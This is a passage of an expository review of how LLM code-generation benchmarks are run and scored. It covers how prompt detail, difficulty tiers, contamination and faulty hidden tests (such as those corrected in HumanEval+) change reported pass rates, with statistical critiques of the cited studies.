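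These themes are plausible causes of the higher scores, since scores rose along with them. But the themes all increased together, and the researchers did not remove one kind of detail while keeping the others. They leave that test to future work.

*How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (Onagh and Nayebi, 2026) provides more direct evidence from a randomised experiment in which 72 participants each wrote a Python function with ChatGPT-4o. One task was to suggest meeting times that "respect typical working hours", with no definition of those hours. A third of the participants prompted the model however they liked. Another third first filled in a template with the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The rest first filled in a longer template that also covered what must always be true, what the program must never do, how it should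 treat edge cases and how it should break ties.

All three groups had the same 33 hidden tests for each task. Compared with free prompting, the shorter template reduced test failures by 8.7% and the longer one by 47.2%. The failures that the extra questions targeted fell the most. For example, violations of rules that must always hold fell by 66.1%, and failures caused by unsupported assumptions fell by 59.5%.

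So deciding the awkward cases in advance helped far more than filling in a standard form, which had little effect. Participants could send as many messages as they liked, so these are not one-shot success rates, and part of the benefit may come from the extra thought that the longer template required. The experiment still supports Zi and colleagues' guess that edge cases matter.

### BigCodeBench's two versions of each task

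BigCodeBench is a set of 1,140 Python tasks that mostly involve calling software libraries. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui, 2025) describes the two prompts that come with each task. The Complete version is a detailed docstring (the documentation at the top of a function) with a description, parameter types, usage examples and notes. The Instruct version condenses this into a short request like one a person might type. Both versions have the same tests, about 5.6 per task.

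In 2024, the best models solved about 60% of the tasks from the docstring and 50% from the short instruction, according to *An evaluation of LLM code generation capabilities through graded exercises* (2024), against 97% for people. Dos Santos, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *Conv-to-Bench*, list both scores for six smaller models:

| Model | Full docstring | Short instruction | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
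| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 48.8% | 40.4% | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 43.8% | 35.5% | 8.3 |
| CodeQwen1.5 7B | 43.6% | 39.6% | 4.0 |
| CodeGemma 7B | 39.3% | 32.3% | 7.0 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 31.7% | 28.5% | 3.2 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 25.7% | 21.9% | 3.8 |

All six models scored three to eight points lower with the short instruction. The choice of prompt can also change the ranking. DeepSeek-Coder and CodeQwen score almost the same with the docstring, but CodeQwen leads by four points with the short instruction.

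The gap is less regular on BigCodeBench-Hard, a subset of 148 difficult tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 33.8% with the docstring and 23.6% with the instruction. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B scored 20.3% with either. Two models did slightly better with the instruction, CodeQwen by five tasks and CodeLlama 13B by four, which could easily be chance.

The tasks and tests are the same, so the gap must come from the prompts. The docstring has more facts, includes examples and looks like code, and the gap alone doesn't show which of these differences matters. Some short instructions may also omit something that the tests require. The section on hidden tests covers this problem.

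### How much a name already tells the model

An early study of graded prompts may help explain why Snake is unusual. *Testing LLMs on Code Generation with Varying Levels of Prompt Specificity* (Murr, Grainger and Gao, 2023) describes a benchmark of 104 prompts, four for each of 26 coding problems. GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, wrote the problems and the prompts.

Each prompt contained a plain statement of the problem, the statement with example tests, the tests alone, or the tests alone with generic names. The five models' combined scores were 222 out of 315 for the statement, 228 for the statement with tests, and 231 for the tests alone, which are too close to rank. Replacing the names with generic ones reduced the score from 231 to 200, a much larger difference.

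PartialOrderEval's least detailed prompts show the same effect. The 14B Qwen model solved 29 of the 60 OpenMP problems from function signatures alone, such as the one for `prefixSum`. A programmer who knows that term needs little else to write the function, and the same is true of "Snake game".

But the name helps only if the prompt asks for the usual version of the program. Cai and colleagues' version of Snake has unusual rules for the edges of the board, and it also requires a speed of exactly eight steps per second and a "Press R to Restart" message after a loss. A model that relied on the name would get much of this wrong.

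### When removing detail helps

In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can write better code when a prompt lacks detail or contains errors. They made three damaged versions of nearly every problem but kept the tests the same: one version had vaguer words, one had a single constraint removed, and one had typing and formatting errors. Ten models then tried the 164 HumanEval problems and 1,055 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems.

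On HumanEval, damaging the prompts changed about four solutions from fail to pass for every ten it changed from pass to fail. On LiveCodeBench, the two kinds of change were almost equally common, with a ratio of 0.99.

One reason is that contest problems usually give the same information several times. In one problem, the task is to find the smallest possible sum of an array of "distinct positive integers" in which no two numbers add up to k. The researchers deleted "distinct positive". Without those words, the description is meaningless, since negative numbers could make the sum as small as you like. But the prompt still had a worked example with the answer 18, from which a model could work out the missing condition. HumanEval's short descriptions repeat less information.

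Sometimes the deleted detail had been misleading. One problem asks for the shortest route that visits every city on a road network, and says that no road is longer than 10⁹. This limit, which appeared next to a warning about overflow, apparently led a model to use the longest single road in its formula instead of the longest path. It answered 14 when the right answer was 11. Without the limit, it chose the correct method.

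This explanation is plausible, but chance would also produce a ratio near one, because almost any change to a prompt can turn a borderline problem from a fail to a pass or the reverse. The better evidence is 69 LiveCodeBench problems on which several models consistently improved.

### Instructions that add nothing about the program

Many prompts also contain instructions that don't depend on the task, such as "you are an expert programmer". Two experiments from 2026 measured the effect of these instructions.

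Cheng and Mastropaolo (2026), in *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models*, varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. Their shortest version has 21 tokens and only tells the model to generate code from a description. Each of the next four adds a rule: follow the function signature, handle invalid inputs, think step by step before coding, and cover enough edge cases to pass all potential tests. The longest has 117 tokens. They tested four models on CoderEval, a set of 230 Java and 230 Python functions.

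Cheng and Mastropaolo compared pairs of prompts with McNemar's test, which suits experiments where both prompts are tested on the same problems. The test counts only the problems that the model solves with one prompt but not the other. The model solves b of these with the first prompt and c with the second. If the choice of prompt made no difference, each of these problems would be equally likely to fall in either group, so the test calculates how likely a split at least as uneven as the observed one would be. The odds ratio is b divided by c. The researchers also applied Holm's correction, which makes the test stricter when a study compares several pairs.

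Given no worked examples and run at temperature zero, GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, solved 39.6% of the Java problems with the shortest system prompt and between 37.8% and 42.2% with the others. It solved 20.9% of the Python problems with the shortest prompt and between 17.0% and 24.3% with the others. None of these differences was statistically significant.

Adding three fixed worked examples to the prompt changed the picture in Java. The model's score fell to 14.3% with the shortest system prompt, then climbed with each added rule to 29.6% with the longest. The odds ratio between these two was 5.38, which together with the success rates implies that 43 problems worked only with the longest prompt and 8 only with the shortest. (An odds ratio of 5.38 doesn't mean five times as many working programs. The number of working programs roughly doubled, from 33 to 68.)

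The score of 29.6% is still well below the 39.6% that the model reached with the shortest prompt and no examples, so the extra rules mostly recovered some of the points lost by adding examples. Examples chosen for their similarity to the task lowered the score less, and with these the longer system prompts brought it back to around 40%. In Python, the longer prompts made no significant difference with or without examples.

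Jadhav and colleagues varied a prompt's output format (none, JSON or XML), persona (none, a generic developer or a senior expert) and urgency (none, a request for care, or a production emergency with jobs at stake). They tested all 27 combinations on HumanEval+, which keeps HumanEval's problems and adds many more tests.

Personas changed scores by at most 1.7 points on average. Some additions helped older models. GPT-4o-mini scored 73.8% with the bare prompt, 79.3% when it had to answer in JSON, and 82.9% when the prompt included the emergency. The GPT-4.1 models' scores changed little, with only six to seven points between their best and worst combinations.

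The researchers' main interest was how the additions combine. They added up the separate effects to predict the score for each combination, then subtracted the prediction from the actual score:

interaction = actual − (bare prompt + format effect + persona effect + urgency effect)

For GPT-4o-mini with JSON, an expert persona and a request for care, the predicted score was 85.4% and the actual score was 73.2%, an interaction of −12.2 points. The bare prompt scored 73.8%, a difference of one problem. The combination therefore lost the gains from the separate additions and scored about the same as the bare prompt.

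The prediction is also sensitive to the score for the bare prompt. Each effect is a difference from that score, so if that score is two points too low, all three effects are two points too high and the prediction is four points too high. Every interaction for that model would look worse than it is. Testing several paraphrases of the bare prompt would have reduced this risk.

GPT-4o-mini lost 22 problems and gained 6 when the prompt changed from the emergency alone to the JSON combination, an odds ratio of 3.67 (McNemar's test, p = 0.004). This is some evidence that the combination lowers the score, but it compares the best single addition with the worst triple combination, and picking the extremes after seeing the results makes a small p-value more likely. Comparing JSON alone with the same combination gives p = 0.076.

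The strangest result came from the reasoning model o3-mini, which scored 59.8% with the bare prompt and at least 77% with any addition. Jadhav and colleagues attribute this to its hidden reasoning. Such a large jump from almost any extra sentence could also mean that something went wrong in the bare condition, for example when the grading software extracted code from free-form answers.

None of these additions gives any information about the function the model has to write, yet they changed GPT-4o-mini's score by up to 15 points. When a study adds detail to its prompts, the extra text alone could change scores by that much.

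### Detail and demands

A researcher might add "include a restart page" to a prompt for Snake. If the tests already checked for a restart page, the sentence is extra detail about something the model needed to do anyway. If the tests check for the page only when the prompt mentions it, the sentence is an extra demand that gives the model more ways to fail. If nobody checks for the page, as may have happened in the Snake study, the sentence can only lower the score.

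PartialOrderEval varies its prompts mostly by adding detail. All 41 prompts for a problem share one set of hidden tests, so a longer prompt never makes the tests harder. The longer prompts describe a solution that passes the tests, though a model can still misread a long prompt.

In the Snake study, the game's name alone was enough 90% of the time, so more detail could improve the score only slightly, just as the full prompts didn't improve on HumanEval's original ones. Yang and colleagues' longer prompts also added requirements.

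Extra demands don't fully explain the lower scores, though. GLM-4's biggest drop came at level 2, which mostly restates the ordinary rules of the game. Something in that description may have misled the model, as the road limit did in the contest problem. The step from level 2 to level 3 comes closest to adding only demands, and there the two models' combined passes fell only from 20 of 40 to 16 of 40, which could easily be chance.

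To separate the two effects, an experiment has to vary them separately. A version for Snake would need four prompts and two fixed pass rules:

| Program | Short prompt | Detailed prompt | Pass rule for both prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic Snake | Asks for Snake | Spells out every rule | The rules of Snake |
| Snake with a restart page | Asks for Snake with a restart page | Spells out every rule and how the page works | The rules of Snake and a working restart page |

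Comparing scores across a row measures the effect of detail, since the program and the pass rule stay the same, and comparing them down a column measures the effect of the extra demand. Yang and colleagues' levels 1, 2 and 4 roughly belong in the top row and level 3 in the bottom right, so they had no short prompt for the harder program.

The model version, temperature, output format and number of attempts should also be the same in all four cells, and the runs should be in random order. Length alone can change scores, so a fifth prompt that adds irrelevant text to the short request would help show how much of any difference comes from length. Someone should check that the short prompts contain enough information for the code to pass. The name "Snake" probably covers everything except what happens at the walls, so that short prompt would need a sentence about that.

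## How tasks are sorted by difficulty

Researchers can sort tasks into difficulty tiers using people's grades, ratings based on contest results, or a count of how many of several models fail each task. These methods often disagree, and a task may be rated hard because the algorithm is difficult, the request is unclear or the output format is unusual.

### Grades given by people

Codewars is a website where programmers solve exercises that other members have written. Each exercise has a grade, from kyu 8 for the easiest to kyu 1 for the hardest. A kyu 8 exercise might be to check whether a number is even. A kyu 1 or 2 exercise might be to write a program that plays Minesweeper perfectly, or a function of under 128 characters that calculates the area where two circles overlap.

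*An evaluation of LLM code generation capabilities through graded exercises* used these grades to test GPT-4o-mini in 2024 on 14,346 exercises in eight languages: JavaScript, Python, C, R, Julia, Solidity, Fortran and COBOL. The model received the same description, template and sample tests that a human user sees. Its program then had to pass a larger set of hidden tests.

The model had a higher success rate than Codewars users at kyu 8 and 7, and about the same rate from kyu 6 to kyu 4. It did much worse than users at kyu 3 and solved nothing at kyu 2 or 1. The human rate is the share of users who finished an exercise after starting it, so people who lost interest count as failures and people who needed ten tries count as successes.

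An exercise has the same grade in every language, but the model's results depended heavily on the language. Its Python and JavaScript solutions to the hardest exercises often failed only because they ran too slowly, while many of its COBOL programs contained syntax errors.

To find out what predicted success, the study fitted a simple statistical model to features of each exercise, such as its grade, its age and the number of people who had finished it. This model guessed correctly whether GPT-4o-mini would succeed 74.9% of the time. The study then used SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the inputs that produced it. Difficulty accounted for 46.6% of the total, signs that solutions might have leaked into the training data for 37.4%, and the programming language for 16%. (The paper's abstract says that success rises with difficulty, but its results show the opposite. Kyu numbers run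 backwards, which may explain the slip.)

The 37.4% is a weak estimate of leakage. It is based on the exercise's age and how many people have completed it, and an exercise may have many completions just because it is easy.

Older exercises were easier than newer ones of the same grade for people, and even more so for the model. Codewars' grading standards may have changed, or solutions to older exercises may have spread online. A search for "codewars" on GitHub, the code-sharing site, found about 38,500 public repositories. The data can't separate the two explanations, but either would mean that a kyu 5 exercise from 2013 and one from 2024 are not equally hard.

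LeetCode, a site for practising interview problems, labels its problems Easy, Medium and Hard. The best current models pass nearly all the problems at every level, so the labels barely separate them. *PerfArena* (2026) tests models on 33 LeetCode problems at each level in seven programming languages. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both passed 100% of the Easy and Medium problems, and they passed 99% and 97% of the Hard ones, respectively. Weaker models still do worse on Hard problems. GPT-5.4 mini passed 99% of the Easy problems but only 73% of the Hard ones.

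Asking a language model to grade difficulty hasn't worked well, at least with older models. In *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments*, Tabib and Deedar (2025) found that GPT-4o matched LeetCode's label on 37.75% of 1,825 problems. Guessing at random among the three labels would match about a third. A conventional machine-learning model reached 86%, but it relied on numbers such as the limits on input size and the share of submissions that LeetCode accepts, which already measures how well people did on the problem.

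### Contest ratings

Codeforces, a website that runs frequent programming contests, rates both contestants and problems. It adapts the Elo system from chess, in which the gap between two ratings gives the chance of winning. After a contest, a problem gets a rating of 2,000 if a contestant rated 2,000 would have had a 50% chance of solving it. More generally,

chance of solving = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − r)/400))

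where d is the problem's rating and r the contestant's. A contestant rated 2,000 has a 91% chance with a problem rated 1,600, a 9% chance at 2,400 and a 0.3% chance at 3,000.

*LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) sorts 584 problems into three tiers by difficulty rating. The problems come from Codeforces, the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) for university teams, and the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) for school pupils. Problems rated up to 2,000 are easy, those above 2,000 and up to 3,000 are medium, and those above 3,000 are hard. More than 99.9% of participants fail to solve the hard ones.

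Each model got the same short prompt, which asked for a C++ program, and had no tools. These were some of the scores in 2025:

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 83.1% | 53.5% | 0% | 2,116 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.4% | 25.4% | 0% | 1,992 |
| o3-mini | 77.5% | 16.9% | 0% | 1,777 |
| GPT-4o | 9.9% | 0% | 0% | 592 |

Every percentage for the easy and medium tiers is a multiple of 1/71, so the scores probably come from 71 problems per tier rather than all 584.

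The last column gives each model a rating, as if it were a contestant. Zheng and colleagues choose the value of r that makes the model's passes and failures most likely under the formula above, with a mild starting assumption that pulls extreme ratings towards the middle. This method is why o3-mini is rated 215 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro even though o3-mini solved more easy problems.

O4-mini-high solved 75% of the problems on two pointers, a simple technique for scanning a list, and 37% of those on segment trees, a data structure for fast queries. The problems had average ratings of 1,777 and 2,629, respectively. If every problem had its group's average rating, the formula would give the model 1,777 + 400 × log₁₀(0.75/0.25) = 1,968 for two pointers and 2,537 for segment trees, close to the published ratings of 1,923 and 2,495. The model rated much higher on segment trees despite its lower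 pass rate because those problems were harder.

### What olympiad medallists saw in the failures

Medallists from international programming contests compared 125 failed submissions by o3-mini with 125 by human contestants of similar rating. The model's programs had 34 more errors in the algorithm's logic and 25 fewer in its implementation than the humans' programs. Only the humans made mistakes in setting initial values or formatting input and output.

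The model also had 45 more submissions that failed the sample inputs in the problem statement. People normally run those samples before submitting, but the model could not run its code, so this difference comes from the single-completion setup as much as from the model.

The medallists also labelled problems by the kind of thinking they require. Models did well when a problem called for a known template or a long but systematic derivation. They did worse when it depended on a key observation, even though the program might then take only twenty lines. Most models had ratings below 1,500 on these problems, many of which are about games and puzzles. A problem's Codeforces rating doesn't show these differences because it is based only on how many people solved the problem.

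### Contest results since 2025

Models no longer all score 0% on the hard tier. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that an open model with only 30 billion parameters solved at least one hard LiveCodeBench Pro problem within eight attempts. In February 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* page gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a LiveCodeBench Pro rating of 2,887, up from 2,439 for Gemini 3 Pro. Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* page, for the original, easier benchmark, lists a top score of 90.52% for Claude Fable 5.1. Vals AI no longer runs that benchmark on new models because scores have saturated.

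AI systems have also beaten the best people in live contests. At the 2025 ICPC World Finals, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems, while the best human team solved 11. OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad, quoted on programmer Simon Willison's blog, said the system's first answer was correct on 11 problems and it solved the last on its ninth submission. In July 2026, another OpenAI system solved all five problems at the AtCoder World Tour Finals and scored 8,300 points against 4,300 for the best human, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) reports that a system called Ultra-CC scored 535.4 at the 2026 IOI, ahead of the top contestant's 498.27.

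None of these results is a success rate for single completions. The ICPC system was a group of models, one of which chose the answers to submit, and the AtCoder system spent about three hours on one problem. Extra attempts also raise ratings a lot. In the LiveCodeBench Pro experiments, o4-mini at medium effort was rated 1,793 with one attempt per problem and 2,334 with ten.

A problem that is hard for people may be easy for a model. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that its Gemini system solved Problem C at the same ICPC finals within half an hour, though no university team solved it.

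### How stable the ratings are

A rating depends heavily on how researchers calculate it, although it looks more exact than a label such as "hard". In *When Elo Lies*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), who are not the team behind LiveCodeBench Pro, built a test set from 37 Codeforces contests. They rated five models on eight of them, two from each of the site's four divisions, by where each model would have finished among the human participants. The choice of contest matters most in this method. DeepSeek v3.1 was rated 2,070 in Division 2 contests and 948 in Division 4, which is for beginners.

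A model's Codeforces rating also depends on how the test is run. Codeforces penalises wrong submissions made before a correct one, and one model's rating changed by 394 points depending on whether its failed programs were submitted first or last. Repeating the same contests changed one model's average rating by 349 points. These effects may help explain why DeepSeek-R1's rating was reported as 2,029 at its release and 1,530 later.

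The two teams got opposite results. In LiveCodeBench Pro, ten models had an average rating of 1,422 in Division 4 and 1,174 in Division 1, the hardest. In *When Elo Lies*, Kimi K2 was rated much higher in Division 1 (2,388.5) than in Division 4 (1,500.5), probably because beating beginners can raise a model's rating only so far. MiniMax-M2 also got exactly 1,500.5 in Division 4, which appears to be the highest possible rating there.

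Contests without ratings need another way to sort problems by difficulty. *Idea First, Code Later* (2026) takes 83 problems from seven university-level contests, ranks the problems in each contest by the share of human teams that solved them, and divides each ranking into thirds. This method is simple and uses real results, but the tiers are relative to each contest, so the easiest third of a hard contest could be harder than the hardest third of an easy one.

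### Counting how many models fail

The most direct way to find out which tasks are hard for models is to run models on them. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) gave 865 tasks to six models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-3.2-24B, Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek-V3. The tasks came from HumanEval, LiveCodeBench, BigCodeBench-Hard with its short instructions, and MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. Each model wrote one program per task, and a task's difficulty was the number of models that failed it, from 0 to 6.

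| Models that failed | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 113 | 318 | 43 | 14 |
| 1 | 22 | 45 | 19 | 11 |
| 2 | 16 | 6 | 25 | 9 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 14 | 12 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 18 | 11 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 21 | 15 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 35 | 76 |
| Total | 164 | 378 | 175 | 148 |

All six models solved 488 tasks and all six failed 114. Of the 114, BigCodeBench-Hard supplied 76 and LiveCodeBench 35.

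The models largely failed on the same tasks. If they had failed independently at the same rates, all six would have failed together on about 2 LiveCodeBench tasks and 21 BigCodeBench-Hard tasks. So the count measures something about the task, but it doesn't show whether the problem is difficult or the test is faulty, since either would make every model fail.

Giving each model only one attempt also makes the categories less reliable. If each of the six models solves a task 30% of the time, there is a 12% chance that all six fail it, and it is then grouped with tasks that no model could solve. This makes the hardest group a poor basis for comparing new models with the original six. The six score 0% on it by construction, so a seventh model that solved ten of its 114 tasks might be no better than they are. The problem is worse when a benchmark sets its tiers from one model's scores.

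### Whether complicated code explains the failures

Sharifloo and colleagues measured six features of each task's reference solution that might be expected to make the program harder for models to write: its length, its function calls, its data structures, its use of recursion, how deeply it nests one structure inside another, and its cyclomatic complexity, which increases with every branch and loop.

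They then calculated how well each feature predicted the failure rate, using R², the share of the variation that a straight-line fit accounts for. On LiveCodeBench, longer and more branching solutions went with more failures, with p-values below 0.000001. But the best single feature had an R² of 0.32, which left about two-thirds of the variation unexplained.

R² was negligible on HumanEval and MBPP, partly because the models failed so few of those tasks that there was little variation to explain.

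On BigCodeBench-Hard, length and nesting depth had R² values of 0.14 to 0.15, with p-values of 0.07 to 0.09, which Sharifloo and colleagues treat as weak and not significant. These figures are inconsistent, because an R² of 0.14 across 148 tasks would have a p-value far below 0.001. The published p-values would be right for about 20 data points, so either the regression used a small part of the data or one set of numbers is wrong. The link between complexity and failure on this benchmark is therefore uncertain, though even an R² of 0.15 would be small.

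### What went wrong on the 114 tasks

Sharifloo and colleagues read the programs for all 114 tasks together with the tests they failed and found four patterns. A task could show more than one pattern, so the counts add up to 183.

| Failure pattern | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench-Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong problem mapping | 1 | 0 | 20 | 24 | 45 |
| Flawed or incomplete algorithm | 0 | 1 | 31 | 35 | 67 |
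| Formatting mistakes | 0 | 0 | 10 | 32 | 42 |
| Edge case mishandling | 0 | 1 | 1 | 27 | 29 |

In wrong problem mapping, the model solves a familiar problem instead of the one in the prompt. One HumanEval task is to check whether a string of square brackets contains a nested pair. All six models used the standard method for a textbook exercise, checking whether the brackets balance.

In a flawed algorithm, the general approach is right but a step is missing or wrong. On one BigCodeBench-Hard task, which asks for a sales forecast, the models processed the data and fitted a regression correctly but did not account for trends that rise and then fall.

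Edge cases are unusual inputs. One task asks for a program that converts the files in a folder to CSV, a simple table format. Every model's program handled the files at the top level but missed those in subfolders.

Formatting mistakes happen when the method is correct but the output has the wrong form. One LiveCodeBench task required the answer as a quoted string, "23", but the models returned 23 without the quotes.

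Formatting mistakes contributed to a larger share of universal failures on BigCodeBench-Hard (32 of 76, or 42%) than on LiveCodeBench (10 of 35, or 29%), the other of the two harder benchmarks. A large part of BigCodeBench-Hard's difficulty therefore comes from how exactly the output must match, which has little to do with whether the model can do the task.

Some of the prompts are also ambiguous. For example, a task may ask for a CSV file without naming its columns while the tests expect particular names, so a model passes only if it guesses them. Audits of benchmarks also look for this problem. Sharifloo and colleagues conclude that some of these failures don't reflect weaknesses in the models. They don't say how many of the 76 tasks are ambiguous, and they report no measure of agreement between labellers, so the counts are best read as approximate.

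### Why an older model beat Claude Sonnet 4

Claude Sonnet 4 failed the fewest tasks on HumanEval and LiveCodeBench, while Llama-3.3-70B, a 2024 model, failed 32 on HumanEval and 100 on LiveCodeBench. But on BigCodeBench-Hard, Llama failed 101 tasks, the fewest of all six models, and Claude failed 109.

Sharifloo and colleagues examined the tasks that Llama solved and other models didn't. Llama often followed the prompt literally, while stronger models made sensible assumptions that caused them to fail the tests. One task was to go through all the addresses in a computer network. By convention, programs skip the first and last addresses, which are used to identify the network and to broadcast to every machine on it. Claude skipped them and failed, while Llama included them, as the prompt asked, and passed.

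Llama solved eight more tasks than Claude, and a net six of those come from the 15 tasks that only one model solved. Llama alone solved eight of these 15, and Claude two. This fits the explanation, since a literal reading would help most on tasks where the other models' code all relied on the same assumption.

But the lead could also be luck. The results table shows at least five tasks that Claude passed and Llama failed, so the most lopsided split possible is 13 to 5 in Llama's favor. McNemar's test gives p = 0.10 for that split and a higher value for any other possible split. One run per model can't establish that Llama was better here. The network example does show how a model can lose points for following good practice, and whether it should lose them depends on what the user wanted.

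### Tasks the model has already seen

A task is easier for a model if its solution was in the training data, and no difficulty label shows this. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code quality, reports that popular code benchmarks overlap substantially with public training data and that models score higher on the overlapping part. Rating difficulty by counting failures can make the problem worse, because a famous task that every model has memorised goes into the easiest category.

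To avoid testing a model on problems it may have seen in training, evaluators usually use problems published after its training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. LiveCodeBench records each problem's contest date for this purpose. A problem set stops meeting this condition for models with later cutoffs. LiveCodeBench Pro's last public set covers July to September 2025, so, as *Beyond Passing Tests* points out, testing 2026 models without this risk requires newer contests.

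Dates can also be used to estimate the effect of exposure. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) compares a model's pass@1 on LiveCodeBench problems from before and after its training cutoff. Contest problems may have become harder over the same period, so the paper makes the same comparison for models whose cutoffs are later than every problem. Any gap in those models' scores must come from the problems themselves.

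For the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3, the estimated gap was 5.1 points, with a confidence interval from −1.3 to 11.5. The gaps were larger when the paper split the problems at April or May 2024 than at the model's real cutoff in July, so the paper doesn't claim to have detected leakage. Exposure may well have helped the model, but the effect was too diffuse to measure this way.

New problems can also be harder for other reasons. In LiveCodeBench Pro, o4-mini-high's rating fell from above 2,300 to around 1,900 over a series of recent contests, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell to around 1,400. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues suggest that contest organisers may have started choosing problems that language models fail to solve, to stop contestants from cheating with the models.

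### How the mix of tiers moves an average

Even with perfect labels, an overall success rate depends on how many tasks come from each tier. The following numbers are invented. Suppose two models have these success rates:

| Tier | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 85% |
| Medium | 60% | 70% |
| Hard | 10% | 25% |

One benchmark has 70% easy tasks, 20% medium and 10% hard. Model A solves 95% of the easy tasks, 60% of the medium and 10% of the hard, so it scores 0.7 × 95 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.1 × 10 = 79.5%. Model B scores 76.0%. A second benchmark has 20% easy tasks, 30% medium and 50% hard. With the same success rates at each level, model A scores 42.0% and model B 50.5%. The change in the mix of tasks almost halves A's score and reverses the ranking.

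A published average depends on how its problems are weighted. *Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025) is a benchmark of 235 problems from past ICPC World Finals and IOI contests. O4-mini-high had a pass@1 of 15.85% on it, compared with 98.5% on HumanEval. The 15.85% is the plain average of the model's scores on the 146 ICPC problems (25.21%) and the 89 IOI problems (6.48%), so both contests have equal weight. Weighting every problem equally would give 18.1%.

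The Codewars study used a third approach, giving harder exercises more weight. It multiplied the success rate at each grade by the points Codewars awards for that grade, which rise roughly exponentially with difficulty, and added up the results. GPT-4o-mini scored 36.1 in Python. A model that solved every exercise up to kyu 4 and none harder would have scored 87. Each of these weightings is defensible, and publishing the success rate and number of tasks for each tier lets readers apply their own.

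## Grading by hidden tests, and what faulty tests do to scores

Most of the success rates in the earlier sections come from hidden tests, which can pass wrong code and fail correct code. Researchers have audited several popular coding benchmarks for these errors, and correcting them can change a model's score by more than ten points.

### HumanEval and its tests

Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval's 164 problems by hand because Codex had trained on a large share of GitHub, which already held solutions to many existing exercises. Each prompt is a function's signature and a docstring, often with examples. The model writes the body of the function, and the program must pass every test for that problem. Problems have 7.7 tests on average.

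One problem asks for the sum of the odd numbers in the even positions of a list, and gives 12 as the answer for [5, 8, 7, 1]. The example shows that positions count from zero, which puts 5 and 7 in positions 0 and 2. Counting from one would put 8 and 1 in the even positions and give an answer of 1. A single sample from Codex solved this problem about 17% of the time.

Running code that nobody has read is risky, so Chen and colleagues ran every program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that protects the host computer and blocks nearly all network connections.

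Before HumanEval, researchers often scored generated code with BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts the short runs of words a text shares with a reference. Chen and colleagues found that similarity to a reference was a poor guide to correctness, and argued that programmers judge code by whether it passes tests.

### HumanEval+: the same problems with 80 times the tests

Seven or eight tests can easily miss a bug. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, kept HumanEval's problems and built a much larger set of tests, called HumanEval+, in four steps:

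1. ChatGPT received the reference solution and some existing test inputs, and suggested about 30 difficult new inputs for each problem.
2. A program altered these at random to make about 1,000 more per problem. It might raise or lower a number by 1, repeat an item in a list, or delete part of a string, so a new input usually had the same form as the old one.
3. For 83 of the problems, the researchers wrote contracts, which are conditions that an input must meet, such as being greater than zero. They discarded inputs that broke a contract.
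4. They ran the model's program and the reference solution on every input and compared the results. A program failed if any result differed.

The average number of tests per problem rose from 9.6, by their count, to 764.

The old tests missed an error in ChatGPT's program for problem 58. The task is to return the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. The program sorted the common elements correctly, but its last step converted them to a set, and a Python set doesn't keep its items in order.

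In the standard version of Python, a small set stores each whole number in one of eight slots, chosen by its remainder after division by eight, and reads the slots out from first to last. In one of the original tests, the common elements are 2, 3 and 4, which happen to come out sorted. A HumanEval+ test uses [6, 8, 1] as both lists. Since 8 goes in the first slot, the program returns 8, 1, 6 instead of 1, 6, 8.

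### How far the scores fell

These are some of the pass@1 scores from 2023, with one answer per problem at temperature zero:

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% | 12.2 |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 9.8 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama 34B | 73.2% | 64.6% | 8.6 |
| Phind-CodeLlama 34B | 71.3% | 67.1% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 51.8% | 42.7% | 9.1 |
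| StarCoder 15B | 34.1% | 29.3% | 4.8 |

GPT-4 went from 145 solved problems to 125, so about one in seven of its passes had been false.

Liu and colleagues also report that the new tests changed the ranking. WizardCoder had tied with ChatGPT on the old tests, and Phind-CodeLlama had trailed ChatGPT. Both scored higher than ChatGPT on the new tests, but WizardCoder led by two problems and Phind-CodeLlama by six, with one answer per problem.

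The researchers also drew 200 samples per problem, and by that measure the three models ranked in the same order on the old and new tests. Phind-CodeLlama scored 71.6% on the old tests and 67.0% on the new ones, ChatGPT scored 69.4% and 62.5%, and WizardCoder scored 61.6% and 54.5%. These figures somewhat favour the two open models, which were scored at their best temperature, while ChatGPT was scored at only one. The evidence that the old tests inflated scores is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they put these models in the wrong order.

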